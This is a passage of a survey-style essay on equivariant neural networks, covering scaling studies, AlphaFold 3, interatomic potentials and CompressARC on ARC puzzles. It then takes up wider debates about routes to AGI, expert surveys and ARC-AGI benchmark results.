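Unlike retrieval, which brings in information from outside, an equivariant layer builds an assumption into the model, so nobody disputes that it belongs to the system. Researchers disagree about whether the assumption still helps when a model has enough data and compute to learn it. Even if it does, an assumption about rotation or reordering may have little bearing on general intelligence.

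### Checking the rule by hand

A network $f$ is equivariant to a set of transformations if, for every transformation $g$ in the set and every input $x$,

$$f(g \cdot x) = g \cdot f(x).$$

In words, transforming the input and then running the network gives the same result as running the network and then transforming the output. The simplest example is a convolution, a layer that slides one small set of weights along its input. Take a convolution that doubles each number and adds the number to its left, counting a missing neighbor as zero:

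1. The input $(0, 1, 3, 0, 0)$ gives the output $(0, 2, 7, 3, 0)$.
2. Shifting the input one step to the right gives $(0, 0, 1, 3, 0)$, and the layer turns this into $(0, 0, 2, 7, 3)$.
3. Shifting the first output one step to the right also gives $(0, 0, 2, 7, 3)$, so the rule holds.

A layer with a separate weight for each position fails the same check. Suppose it multiplies the five numbers by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The original input gives $(0, 2, 9, 0, 0)$ and the shifted input gives $(0, 0, 3, 12, 0)$, which is not a shifted copy of the first output. Such a layer would have to learn about each position separately.

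Equivariance also reduces what a network has to learn. The convolution has two weights, whereas a layer that connects all five inputs to all five outputs has 25. Training therefore searches a smaller set of functions, which helps if the right function is in that set.

### Building a symmetry into a layer

Networks that work on molecules often need permutation symmetry, because the order in which a file lists the atoms is arbitrary. A message-passing network gets it by summing the messages each atom receives from its neighbors. A sum doesn't depend on order, so relabeling the atoms only relabels the outputs. Lippmann and Hamprecht (2026) point out in *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* that attention is a form of message passing in which every element is connected to every other. A transformer without positional information is therefore already permutation-equivariant. Language models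 add that information because word order matters.

Rotation is harder to build in because ordinary operations break it. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU leaves the vector $(1, 1)$ unchanged, so an equivariant version would turn the rotated vector $(-1, -1)$ into itself too. ReLU turns it into $(0, 0)$. Lippmann and Hamprecht describe three main ways around this:

- A group convolution applies its filter in many orientations and records the result for each, so rotating the input rearranges the results in a predictable way.
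- A network with tensor features labels each internal quantity as a plain number, a vector or something more complex, and uses only operations that respect the labels.
- Canonicalization rotates the input to a standard orientation, runs an ordinary network, and rotates the output back.

One operation that respects the labels is to scale a vector $v$ by a number that depends only on its length, $f(v) = \varphi(\lVert v \rVert)\,v$. A rotation $R$ doesn't change lengths, so

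$$f(Rv) = \varphi(\lVert Rv \rVert)\,Rv = R\,\varphi(\lVert v \rVert)\,v = R f(v).$$

The alternative is data augmentation, which trains an unmodified network on transformed copies of the data. For example, developers rotate each molecule at random and rotate the correct answer to match. The network then learns the symmetry approximately. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) reports that augmentation over every orientation matched an equivariant network's task performance across orientations but never made the symmetry exact. It also objects that developers rarely cover every orientation, and that a plain network has no built-in way to extend a symmetry to orientations missing from its training data.

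### Two views of built-in structure

*Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues, 2018) argues that AI needs combinatorial generalization, the ability to make new inferences and behaviors from familiar parts, to achieve humanlike abilities. People plan a trip to a new city by combining things they already know how to do, such as taking a plane and finding a restaurant. A network built to represent separate entities and their relations, and to apply the same learned rule to each, should recombine familiar parts more easily.

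Battaglia and colleagues used the term "relational inductive bias" for an assumption about how elements relate to one another, and showed that familiar layers already contain such assumptions. A convolution assumes that nearby elements matter most and that the same rule applies everywhere. A recurrent layer assumes that the same rule applies at every time step. A graph network, which passes messages between nodes, assumes that the order of the nodes doesn't matter. Battaglia and colleagues wanted to combine hand-designed structure with learning from data rather than choose between them, and compared the combination to nature and nurture. They also warned that a bias that doesn't fit the problem can hurt performance.

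*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) draws nearly the opposite conclusion from 70 years of AI research. In chess, Go and speech recognition, researchers first built human knowledge into their systems, which helped for a while, but general methods that could use more computing power later overtook them. Sutton thinks built-in knowledge eventually stops helping and even holds back progress. Encoding it also takes time that researchers could use to improve search or learning. He lists symmetries among the things that researchers should let their systems discover.

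But Sutton's own example from computer vision is more favorable to symmetry. He writes that modern networks discarded older hand-designed features and kept only convolution and "certain kinds of invariances". Convolution is the standard example of a built-in symmetry, so by his account at least one survived. His history is also mostly about theories of how experts think, whereas the rule that a molecule's energy doesn't depend on which way it faces is a fact of physics that more data won't overturn.

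The positions lead to different predictions about scale. If Sutton is right about symmetries, an equivariant network should lead when data and compute are scarce, and a plain one should catch up as both increase. Battaglia and colleagues' position is harder to test this way because recombining familiar parts is a different ability from treating rotated inputs alike. A layer that is equivariant to rotation may not help with a task such as planning a trip, which requires recombining familiar parts.

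### From convolution to vision transformers

Computer vision provided the first large test, though not a controlled one. Convolutional networks dominated image recognition for years, and researchers often credited their built-in treatment of shifted images. Vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them with attention, lack that built-in treatment. With enough data and well-chosen augmentation, they matched or beat convolutional networks.

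Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, checked whether these transformers had learned the symmetry. They transformed an image by a very small amount $t$, ran the model, undid the transformation on the output, and measured how quickly the result moved away from the original:

$$\lim_{t \to 0} \frac{1}{t}\Big(g_t^{-1} f(g_t x) - f(x)\Big).$$

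A perfectly equivariant model scores zero on a measure of equivariance error. Across hundreds of trained models, larger and more accurate ones tended to be more equivariant, whatever their architecture. Trained transformers were often more equivariant to shifts than convolutional networks were.

A convolution is exactly equivariant only to shifts by whole pixels. When a network shrinks an image or applies an operation like ReLU, the result can contain detail too fine for its pixel grid, which then appears as false coarse detail. This effect, called aliasing, breaks equivariance for shifts of half a pixel. So convolutional networks never fully guaranteed equivariance to shifts, though people assumed they did.

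These findings support Sutton, since the models learned the symmetry their architecture lacked from scale and data. They don't show that the learned symmetry caused the better accuracy, because larger models improve in many ways. The measure also covers only tiny transformations, so a model could score well on it and still fail on an image turned upside down.

### AlphaFold 3 gives up a built-in symmetry

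The most influential example is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. Its final structure module represented each amino acid as a small rigid body. The module's attention used distances that stay the same when the whole protein rotates, so a rotated input gave a rotated prediction. AlphaFold 3, published in 2024, replaced this module with a diffusion module, which starts with randomly placed atoms and removes the noise step by step. The new module has no built-in rotation symmetry and learns from randomly rotated and shifted copies of the training structures.

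AlphaFold 3 also covers a wider range of molecules than AlphaFold 2, including DNA, RNA and small drug-like compounds. This was easier because it works directly on atoms rather than on protein building blocks. So the system became more general partly by giving up specialized structure.

However, the redesign is weak evidence about symmetry itself, because AlphaFold 3 also changed many other things, and a plain module's success doesn't show that an equivariant one would have done worse. According to *Zatom-1* (2026), AlphaFold 3 persuaded much of the field that equivariant models are slower, harder to optimize and generally inferior. But the paper reports that an equivariant counterpart of its own plain transformer learned faster and reached higher validation scores on molecular tasks.

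### Colliding objects

Controlled scale tests are more informative than the history. *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compares a standard transformer with one that is equivariant to rotations, reflections and shifts in space. Both have permutation symmetry, and the researchers kept the designs as similar as they could. They simulated 400,000 short scenes in which 3 to 10 rigid objects fall and collide. Each network was given the objects at two moments and had to predict their positions at the next.

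The first experiment fixed compute at $10^{18}$ FLOPs and varied the number of distinct training examples by a factor of 100,000. With little data, the equivariant transformer did far better than the plain one. Augmentation closed this gap when the plain transformer went through the data thousands of times, with newly transformed copies each time.

The second experiment used practically unlimited data and varied the compute from $10^{16}$ to $10^{19}$ FLOPs. The equivariant transformer won at every budget, with about half the loss. The fitted curves were

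$$L_{\text{plain}} = \frac{1.03}{C^{0.268}}, \qquad L_{\text{equivariant}} = \frac{0.14}{C^{0.236}}.$$

On these curves, the plain transformer needs about 21 times as much compute to match the equivariant one at the smallest budget and about 9 times as much at the largest, so equivariance gives a large compute-equivalent gain. The gain shrinks because the exponents differ slightly, and the two curves would meet near $10^{27}$ FLOPs. That crossing is unreliable because the exponents' confidence intervals overlap and it lies eight orders of magnitude beyond the largest run.

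The larger uncertainty comes from how compute was measured. Brehmer and colleagues counted theoretical operations, and two of their models with the same count could differ tenfold in training time. The equivariant code used the hardware less efficiently, so much of a ninefold gain could disappear in practice. They tested only one task, and their largest run was about a millionth the size of the largest language-model runs of the time.

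### Forces between atoms

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that the benefit of equivariance grows with scale. They trained four kinds of message-passing network to predict a molecule's energy and the force on each atom, which normally requires computationally intensive quantum-mechanical calculations. They used up to 34 million molecules, showing each one once, and fitted the loss with the power law $L = F\,C^{-\gamma}$.

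| Network | Treatment of rotation | Exponent $\gamma$ | Fall in loss from ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain message passing | None built in | 0.14 | 28% |
| EGNN | Tracks vectors | 0.17 | 33% |
| GemNet-OC | Uses distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.26 | 44% |
| eSEN | Tracks higher-order geometric features | 0.40 | 60% |

With these exponents, the ratio of the plain network's loss to eSEN's grows by a factor of about 1.8 for every tenfold increase in compute. The ranking was the same when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured training time on identical hardware, which resolves the main doubt about the collision study.

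They also tried to teach the plain network the symmetry through training. One method added five rotated copies of each molecule to the training objective, which took six times the compute per example and left the compute exponent unchanged. In another test, they trained the plain network on 1% of the data for 100 passes. It overfitted without augmentation and returned to its usual exponent of 0.14 with it. Augmentation prevented overfitting but didn't make the network scale like an equivariant one.

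The table doesn't isolate the effect of symmetry, though. EGNN is exactly equivariant to rotation, yet it scales only a little better than the plain network. The large improvements come with GemNet-OC and eSEN, which also represent geometry in much more detail. Raising eSEN's highest feature order from 2 to 4 improved the exponent again, although this didn't change its symmetry. A good part of the benefit therefore seems to come from richer geometric features, which an equivariant design makes easier to use.

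The baseline may also have been weak. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh left out standard transformers because training became unstable, and their plain network got worse as they added layers. Every model had to fit on one graphics processor with 40 gigabytes of memory. Brehmer and colleagues compared designs that were more alike and found similar exponents, so their study gives a better estimate of what symmetry alone contributes.

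### Larger models in 2026

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *A recipe for scalable attention-based MLIPs* (Qu, Wood and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Meta and Berkeley. MLIPs are machine-learning interatomic potentials, the kind of model that Ngo and Ravanbakhsh studied. The study's model, AllScAIP, uses ordinary attention and has to learn rotation symmetry from data. It can also use two optional geometric hints, one about the angles between neighboring atoms and one about distances. The table shows how much the error rose when Qu and colleagues removed both hints.

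| Parameters | Training examples | Change in energy error | Change in force error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 4 million | +20% | +9% |
| 85 million | 4 million | +8% | +10% |
| 35 million | 102 million | +15% | +9% |
| 85 million | 102 million | −4% | +3% |

More data alone barely reduced the value of the hints, and a larger model alone reduced it only for energy predictions. Increasing both nearly eliminated it. The larger model also ran about 3.6 times as fast without the hints, so a developer with plenty of data would probably leave them out. But removing the attention that connects every atom to every other still raised the energy error of the large, hint-free model by 50%, even with 102 million examples.

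AllScAIP learned rotation symmetry in every one of these runs, so the experiment tested geometric hints rather than equivariance. Qu and colleagues report the best energy and force accuracy on this large set of molecules, which is hard to reconcile with a symmetry advantage that grows indefinitely. Their lesson is more selective than Sutton's, because their model still enforces permutation and translation symmetry, conservation of energy, and a rule that the energies of separate parts add up, all of which they expected to be hard to learn precisely.

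Two other studies suggest that how a model learns a symmetry matters. In *Symmetry-Informed Deep Learning for Electromagnetic Scattering* (2026), equivariant models outperformed models trained with data augmentation, even on large datasets. One run suggested that the augmented models might catch up, but only after an extremely large number of passes through the data. *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025) trained a transformer with an extra objective that pushes its internal representations toward equivariance. Accuracy improved as the representations became more equivariant, and the results suggested that augmentation alone may give large models too little guidance.

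Together, the tests show that building the correct symmetry into a network greatly reduces the data it needs and usually reduces the compute. Whether the reduction in compute lasts at the largest scales is unsettled and seems to depend on which non-equivariant design is the baseline.

### Where a symmetry holds

Building a symmetry into a network helps only if the task has that symmetry. A molecule's energy stays the same if you turn the molecule upside down or list its atoms in a different order. But turning a 6 upside down makes it a 9, and reordering the words in "the dog bit the man" can change who got hurt. Rotation has no obvious meaning for a contract or a computer program, so a rotation-equivariant layer doesn't help with either.

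A false symmetry can also make the right answer impossible to reach. Suppose a network must predict which way a ball will move after someone lets go of it, and the network is equivariant to rotation but receives no information about gravity. The ball looks the same from every direction, so $Rx = x$ for every rotation $R$. Equivariance then requires

$$f(x) = f(Rx) = R f(x) \quad \text{for every } R.$$

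Zero is the only vector that no rotation changes, so the network has to predict that the ball stays where it is, however much compute goes into training. Brehmer and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the network the direction of gravity as an input that rotates with the scene. Somebody building a general system would have to anticipate every such exception.

The most widely adopted assumptions are those that require the least structure in the data. Attention treats its inputs as a set and applies the same rule to each, which works for words, image patches and atoms. Developers can add position information where order matters. In Battaglia and colleagues' terms, this is a relational bias, and it is now part of nearly every leading model. Their general argument has therefore held up better than the case for specific geometric symmetries.

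### A network built for ARC puzzles

The clearest attempt to connect equivariance with general intelligence is CompressARC, which Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, tested on the colored-grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. Its network has 76,000 parameters and no training before it meets a puzzle. For each puzzle, it starts from random weights and goes through these steps:

1. Draw a block of random numbers, $z$, from a distribution with adjustable settings.
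2. Turn $z$ into a complete set of grids for the puzzle, including the missing answer.
3. Compare the generated grids with the known ones, and add a penalty for the amount of information in $z$.
4. Adjust the weights and the distribution to reduce the total, and repeat 2,000 times.
5. Submit the two answers that came up most often, with some weighting toward later and more confident ones.

The quantity it minimizes is

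$$L = \mathrm{KL}\big(N(\mu, \Sigma)\,\|\,N(0, I)\big) + \text{cross-entropy on the known grids}.$$

The first term measures the information in $z$ and the second measures the errors. Together they approximate the length of the shortest description of the puzzle, on the theory that a short description will have captured the rule. The approximation leaves out the information needed to describe the weights, an omission Liao and Gu call somewhat reckless.

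The network is equivariant to reordering the examples, swapping colors, and rotating or flipping the grids. A puzzle with three example pairs and four colors besides black has $8 \times 3! \times 4! = 1{,}152$ equivalent versions, and the network initially gives them all the same probability. If a rule depends on a particular color or direction, the system has to encode that dependence in $z$. In one puzzle, the color of a box depends on whether it lies above, below, left or right of the center. CompressARC solved it by storing a small table that matched colors to directions.

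CompressARC solved 20% of the 400 public evaluation puzzles and 34.75% of the easier training puzzles, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle on one consumer graphics card. *ARC Prize 2025*, which records a third-place paper award for the system, calls the generalization of such a small network remarkable. That seems fair, since a U-Net, a standard image network, solved 0.75% when trained only on the puzzle it was given.

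It is unclear how much of this came from the symmetries, because the U-Net comparison changed the network, the training objective and the way of choosing answers all at once. Training the U-Net on transformed copies lowered its score on the training puzzles from 2.5% to 1%. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which learned much the same symmetries from transformed copies, scored about twice as high, but it also trained on hundreds of other puzzles.

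### Knowledge of the benchmark

The four symmetries are not by themselves a serious case of hand-coding. People also expect a puzzle to work the same way in other colors, and Chollet's approach to testing allows knowledge that people share. But Liao and Gu took the symmetries from the transformations that ARC researchers commonly use, and the design contains much more specific knowledge:

- The internal data has separate axes for examples, colors, directions, rows and columns, so a table of colors and directions already had a place to go.
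- Some layers shift a grid by one cell or carry a value across it in each of eight directions. Liao and Gu designed layers to provide particular abilities, such as connecting dots with lines.
- If every example output has the same shape as its input, a rule outside the network assumes that the answer will too.
- The system treats black as a special background color and never uses a color that is absent from the puzzle.

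Liao and Gu acknowledge that they heavily engineered the architecture and used the training puzzles to improve its layers. The network was trained only on the puzzle it was solving, but its design reflects what they learned from other puzzles. In Chollet's terms, some of the experience that other systems get from data is built into this system's priors, so the 20% overstates how efficiently it acquires skills.

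CompressARC can fill gaps, crop grids and extend patterns a short way. It cannot count, plan, repeat an operation many times, or rotate a shape. The network is equivariant to rotation, so it treats a rotated puzzle like the original, but this doesn't give it an operation for turning one object inside a grid.

CompressARC's idea of learning from a single problem by compressing it might generalize. Liao and Gu suggest trying it in drug discovery and protein design, and present it as a possible complementary route to AGI. But each of those fields would need a new network, because this one accepts only colored grids. Researchers would have to choose the symmetries by hand again, which is the kind of work Sutton thinks they should leave to the system.

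### The four claims applied to equivariance

The membership claim is very likely true of permutation symmetry if AGI uses attention or anything like it, but it is much less certain for rotation symmetry. A rotation-equivariant network would most plausibly appear in a specialized tool that an AGI calls, such as a molecular simulator, and AllScAIP suggests that a network without built-in rotation equivariance may be enough even there.

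Equivariance mostly doesn't make AI systems more general. It improves a system's performance, or reduces the training it needs, on tasks that have the symmetry, and it adds nothing elsewhere. "Levels of AGI" distinguishes performance from generality, and equivariance raises only performance. On Chollet's measure, learning from fewer examples would count for something, but the built-in rule counts against it. Battaglia and colleagues' broader idea of reusing one rule across many entities is a stronger candidate for progress toward general intelligence, since attention does this in nearly every field where AI works.

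The bottleneck claim has to rest on equivariance's exact guarantee, since training can supply everything else that equivariance does. The guarantee holds even for orientations that never appeared in the data. This is valuable in long physical simulations, where small errors accumulate, but general intelligence doesn't seem to need it. People have general intelligence even though they recognize upside-down faces much less easily than upright ones.

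Equivariant networks probably have almost no effect on when AGI arrives. A ninefold saving on predicting collisions saves nothing on training a language model, and better models of molecules could speed up AI only through many steps, for instance by improving the materials in chips. The scaling studies do suggest that a larger effect is possible. If an assumption that holds for language and reasoning changed the scaling exponent as much as Ngo and Ravanbakhsh report for molecules, its value would grow with every increase in compute, as the transformer's advantage over recurrent networks did. Rotational symmetry cannot be that assumption, and research on equivariance has not yet produced another candidate.

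## How beliefs about the route to AGI shape the verdict

Two researchers can accept every measurement of a component and still disagree about whether it is a step toward AGI, because they expect AGI to arrive by different routes. A layer that halves the compute needed to train language models will look like progress to someone who expects larger language models to be enough, but only like a saving in compute to someone who thinks they will not lead to AGI. Other critics question the assumption, shared by both, that small gains add up to general intelligence.

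### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticized the belief that AI research moves along a continuum toward machine intelligence, with every small improvement to a program bringing the goal closer. He called this the "first-step fallacy", a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to thinking that a monkey up a tree is on its way to the moon.

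Mitchell (2021) collected newer examples in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*. Admirers of the chess computer Deep Blue called it the first step of an AI revolution, IBM described its question-answering system Watson as a first step into a new era of computing, and GPT-3 was called a "step toward general intelligence".

Dreyfus compared AI progress to a monkey climbing a tree to reach the moon. The monkey does get higher with each branch, but that is no reason to think it can keep climbing past the top of the tree. A rising benchmark score by itself therefore isn't enough to refute his objection. Better evidence would be a method that keeps improving as developers push it further, including on tasks nobody built it for. An explanation of why a method must stop short of AGI would settle the question in Dreyfus's favor, but we don't have one for most AI methods.

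Today's language models owe very little to Deep Blue or Watson, which supports Mitchell's argument. But the successors of GPT-3, another of her examples, kept its basic design and became much broader, as Hendrycks and colleagues' scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5 show. The first-step fallacy is a mistake in reasoning, so committing it doesn't make the conclusion false. The people who called GPT-3 a step had weak grounds at the time, but they seem to have been right about generality.

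The same goes for her history of failed forecasts. Herbert Simon predicted in 1960 that machines would do any human work within twenty years, and carmakers promised full self-driving by 2020. But her list also includes a 2008 forecast by Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, that AI would pass human level in the mid-2020s, which looks much less far-fetched now than it did in 2021.

Mitchell's warning about names is more useful for judging components. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about "wishful mnemonics", such as calling a program's main loop UNDERSTAND. He suggested calling it G0034 instead and checking whether anyone could still be convinced that it implements some part of understanding. The same test would have helped with the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. Describing its two modules as a planner and a worker led some people to expect that the division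 mattered, but replacing both with one ordinary network barely changed the scores.

Mitchell extends the complaint to benchmarks named after a skill, such as reading comprehension, when a model can score well by exploiting statistical shortcuts in the questions. She also warns against assuming that tasks people find hard are hard in general. DeepMind's researchers described Go as one of the most challenging domains, but the psychologist Gary Marcus pointed out that the party game charades is far harder for a machine.

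### Parts that work only together

Goertzel and Wigmore (2011) worried in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?* that real progress might not produce gains on tests. This is nearly the opposite of Dreyfus's concern that gains on tests might not be progress.

Their idea of cognitive synergy is that human-level intelligence depends on several components working together. In their simplified example, a system needs ten components. With eight it is badly impaired, and with six or seven it can hardly do anything. They add a stronger assumption, which they call "tricky" cognitive synergy, that for any given task somebody can build a simple special-purpose program that beats the six-component system. They think this is plausible because a part that has to cooperate with many others is harder to build than a part that works alone.

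Suppose, for illustration, that a general system needs ten components and that its score on a task halves for each one missing. It scores about 6% with six components, 25% with eight and 50% with nine. If a special-purpose program scores 40%, the general system will trail it until the ninth component is in place. That could take years, and observers who compare the two scores will back the wrong project in the meantime.

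However, each new component doubles the score, so anyone who compares the system with its previous version will see steady progress. Before-and-after tests therefore don't mislead people in this version of the hypothesis, although comparisons between projects do. Both would mislead only in a harsher version, in which the score stays near zero until almost everything is in place.

Goertzel and Wigmore conclude that developers of a general system needn't worry much about producing impressive intermediate results. Developers of a hopeless project could make the same argument just as easily as developers of a promising one. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel (2014) held that tests of a finished human-level AGI may be relatively straightforward, such as whether a robot can graduate from university, while measures of partial progress remain "more controversial and problematic". In the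 comments on the 2011 post, Richard Loosemore suggested judging a system by how it learned its skills. Goertzel replied that a developer could fake this by programming in the final abilities and revealing them gradually.

Researchers can test for synergy between components. If it exists, ablations should find large positive interactions, and adding a missing component should raise scores well outside its own area. For example, if a module that gave current models lasting memory also made them markedly better at planning and reasoning, that would be good evidence for synergy, while a gain confined to memory tests would count against it.

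Developments since 2011 mostly count against the tricky version. Goertzel and Wigmore listed tests that they thought a narrow program might game, including answering questions about a story and passing an elementary school reading curriculum. Today, broad language models handle such tasks better than special-purpose reading programs do. Incomplete systems have also been useful at every stage, so progress has been visible along at least one route to broad ability, though that route may not lead all the way to AGI.

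*What General Intelligence Requires* (July 2026) gives a different reason to doubt that benchmark gains show progress. It argues that the available benchmarks don't cover all the structural requirements for general intelligence, so high scores are not evidence that a system meets them. It lists 23 requirements, narrowed from 30 candidates. Each had to be necessary for any general intelligence, not just the human kind, and have support from at least two independent traditions among AI research, anthropology, law and economics.

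The necessity rule is right, but it is very hard to apply when humans are the only example, as the paper admits. One requirement is that a system's symbols be connected to things in the world. The legal argument is that an agent without this connection could not be a witness or sign a contract, but courts also refuse contracts with young children, who are generally intelligent by any sensible standard. The paper's best feature is its five predictions, each tied to a family of benchmarks and to a result that would refute it. These predictions make the paper's objection easier to test than most of its kind, though they also mean that benchmarks can count as evidence after all.

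### Where researchers disagree about the route

Most AI researchers working on general systems agree that some route to AGI exists but disagree about which one. The table lists four common positions. For each one, the last column gives a result that would be hard to explain if that position were correct.

| Position | What counts as progress | What counts for little | What would tell against it |
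|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling present methods is enough | Anything that makes more compute or data usable | Built-in structure that larger models can learn | Scores on important abilities that stay flat as models grow |
| A few ideas are missing | A component that supplies one of those ideas | More of an ability that models already have | Present methods closing the supposed gap without a new idea |
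| Language models are the wrong route | Systems that learn from acting in or observing the world | Better prediction of text | Language models learning unfamiliar environments as well as people do |
| Hybrid symbolic systems are needed | Explicit rules, programs and search combined with neural networks | Better pattern matching | Purely neural systems reasoning reliably on new problems |

*Position* (2026), a paper that favors systems of cooperating AI agents, rejects the scaling view. It quotes DeepMind researchers who wrote in 2022 that a broadly capable agent could "be obtained by scaling data, compute and parameters", then argues that few researchers think AGI has arrived and that each further increase in scale brings a smaller improvement.

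The number of researchers who think AGI has arrived is not evidence of what larger models will do. Improvements do shrink with scale. With the transformer exponent that Gundlach and colleagues measured, 0.093, ten times the compute removes about 19% of the avoidable loss, and halving that loss takes about 1,700 times the compute. This is a severe economic limit. But loss keeps falling along this curve as compute grows, and a modest fall may bring a large gain in some abilities and none in others.

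The meaning of "present methods" also keeps changing. In 2022 it meant data, compute and parameters. Genewein and colleagues now describe the current paradigm as pretraining a large model and then adding further training, longer reasoning at test time, and scaffolding. *AGI, ASI, A\*I*, a collection of researchers' views, notes that people who said three years earlier that nothing else was needed would have missed reasoning models and tool use. People looking at the same models will therefore conclude that scaling worked or that it failed, depending on whether they credit these additions to scaling or to new ideas.

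Leaders of AI companies have mostly been optimistic about AGI without committing to a method. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman, who wrote in February 2025 that systems that "start to point to AGI" were coming into view, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who said AGI could arrive as early as 2026. Amodei's argument, quoted in *AGI, ASI, A\*I*, is to "eyeball the rate" at which abilities have grown. This assumes the continuum Dreyfus objected to, though the record of progress is now much longer than the one he had.

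Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, represents the second position. *AGI, ASI, A\*I* quotes him as saying that half of the company's effort goes into scaling and half into new ideas. Ilya Sutskever took a similar view in a November 2025 interview, where he described the years from 2026 as an age of research and argued that models generalize much worse than people do.

*New Paradigms Won't Save You* disputes the common assumption that AGI must be far away if ideas are missing. It sets an upper limit on the wait for a new paradigm using Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something which has lasted a given time will probably last about as long again. The transformer, nine years old in 2026, would then be replaced by about 2035. The essay adds that most of the five years between the transformer's invention and ChatGPT went into scaling up, whereas a laboratory that found a better design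 in 2030 would already have the computers. The point about scaling is reasonable, but the 2035 estimate is weaker, since a rule of thumb about durations can't show that the missing idea is within reach.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, stated the third position in February 2025 when he said that scaling up large language models would not by itself produce human-level AI. He favors systems that learn how the physical world behaves, largely from video. Sutton reached a similar conclusion for a different reason, arguing in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that language models imitate what people say and have no goal in the world, so there is no basis for judging whether their actions are right. Supporters of scaling often cite his 2019 essay, but he noted that language models also depend on a vast amount of human knowledge in the form of text.

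Marcus has long argued for the fourth position. In 2019, he and Ernest Davis wrote that statistical pattern recognition can't generalize as robustly as people do, and he wants to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. Chollet holds a narrower version. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey published in March 2026, reports his view that AGI needs different architectures rather than larger models, and that these architectures must learn efficiently and combine known operations in new ways.

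The symbolic shorthand that GPT-6 Astra invented for the ARC-AGI-3 games shows how one result can support several positions. Marcus could cite the symbols in support of his view. A supporter of scaling could reply that nobody built them in. Sutton could say that the model learned from its actions only within one game and kept nothing afterward. None of these replies is unreasonable, but the last supports only a weaker claim than "language models can't learn from experience", because they can learn from it for as long as the context lasts.

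### What the surveys asked

In the most cited poll on scaling, 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people for its report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). Of these, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. About 20% were students.

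Fortune presented the 76% figure as support for LeCun, but it supports him only in part. The question concerned only scaling, and it covered all current approaches, not just language models. Hassabis, who thinks that scaling and new ideas are both necessary, could have answered "unlikely" while building the next language model. The 76% therefore includes both people who think language models are a mistake and people who think they need one more invention. The figure also depends on whether respondents counted reasoning models, which were then quite new, as a current approach.

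A second result seems to favor hybrids. The society asked what minimum percentage of "symbolic AI techniques" human-level reasoning would require, and 61.8% said at least 50%, including nearly a quarter who said at least 75%. But just over 55% of participants, about 260 people, chose to answer the questions on reasoning, and they were presumably those most interested in the subject. It is also unclear what "half symbolic" would mean. A neural network that writes a program and runs it to get an answer could count as 5% symbolic if measured by lines of code, or 100% if measured by where the answer came from.

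Expert opinion also moves quickly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and human researchers checked, reviewed a large 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median forecast for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a survey from the year before. The median for the full automation of labor was 2116, though the two definitions sound similar. Changing how a question is framed can move the answer by ten to fifteen years.

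Sarma and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement among experts to definitions, but they say a substantial part remains even when experts share the same definitions and information. People with similar training in the same organization reach very different conclusions from the same data. This is a good reason not to settle the question by a vote. The AAAI poll shows little more than that confidence in scaling alone was a minority view in early 2025 outside the companies doing most of the scaling.

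### The record on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Chollet built the ARC puzzles to resist systems that rely on memorized skills, so language models seemed the most likely to fail, and for years they did. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* reports that no documented approach passed 20% on ARC-AGI-1 before 2024 and that neural networks rarely passed 5%. Then carefully prompted GPT-4o reached 50%, the best competition entry of 2024 reached 55.5%, and OpenAI's o3 reached 87.5% at about $4,500 per task. By February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.0% for $1.88 per task.

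ARC-AGI-2 appeared in March 2025 with the same format as ARC-AGI-1 but harder rules. The average solution takes 2.7 steps instead of 1.3, and later steps depend on earlier ones. Individual people average 60%, although a small panel can solve every task. Leading models scored about 3% in May 2025. By July 2026 the best verified score was 92.5%.

The table shows how much of their ARC-AGI-1 score several systems lost on the harder version, using the survey's figures up to February 2026. The scores for the Hierarchical Reasoning Model come from its developers.

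| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Share of score lost | Cost per ARC-AGI-2 task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 40.3% | 5.0% | 88% | not given |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | 54.2% | 40% | not given |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% | 68.8% | 26% | $3.64 |
| Combination of several models | 94.5% | 72.9% | 23% | $38.90 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 96.0% | 84.6% | 12% | $13.62 |

The survey's newest figures don't fit its central claim that every kind of system does two to three times worse on ARC-AGI-2, a drop it takes as a sign of fundamental limits in combining operations. Gemini 3 Deep Think lost only an eighth of its score, and the July result is higher still. The pattern fit older and small systems well, and the survey acknowledges elsewhere that it depends on scale.

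The survey's better argument is that recent progress reflects "computational investment as much as architectural insight". Entrants in the 2025 competition had a total computing budget of $50 and no internet access. The winning team, NVARC, scored 24% at $0.20 per task, while Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% at about 68 times the cost.

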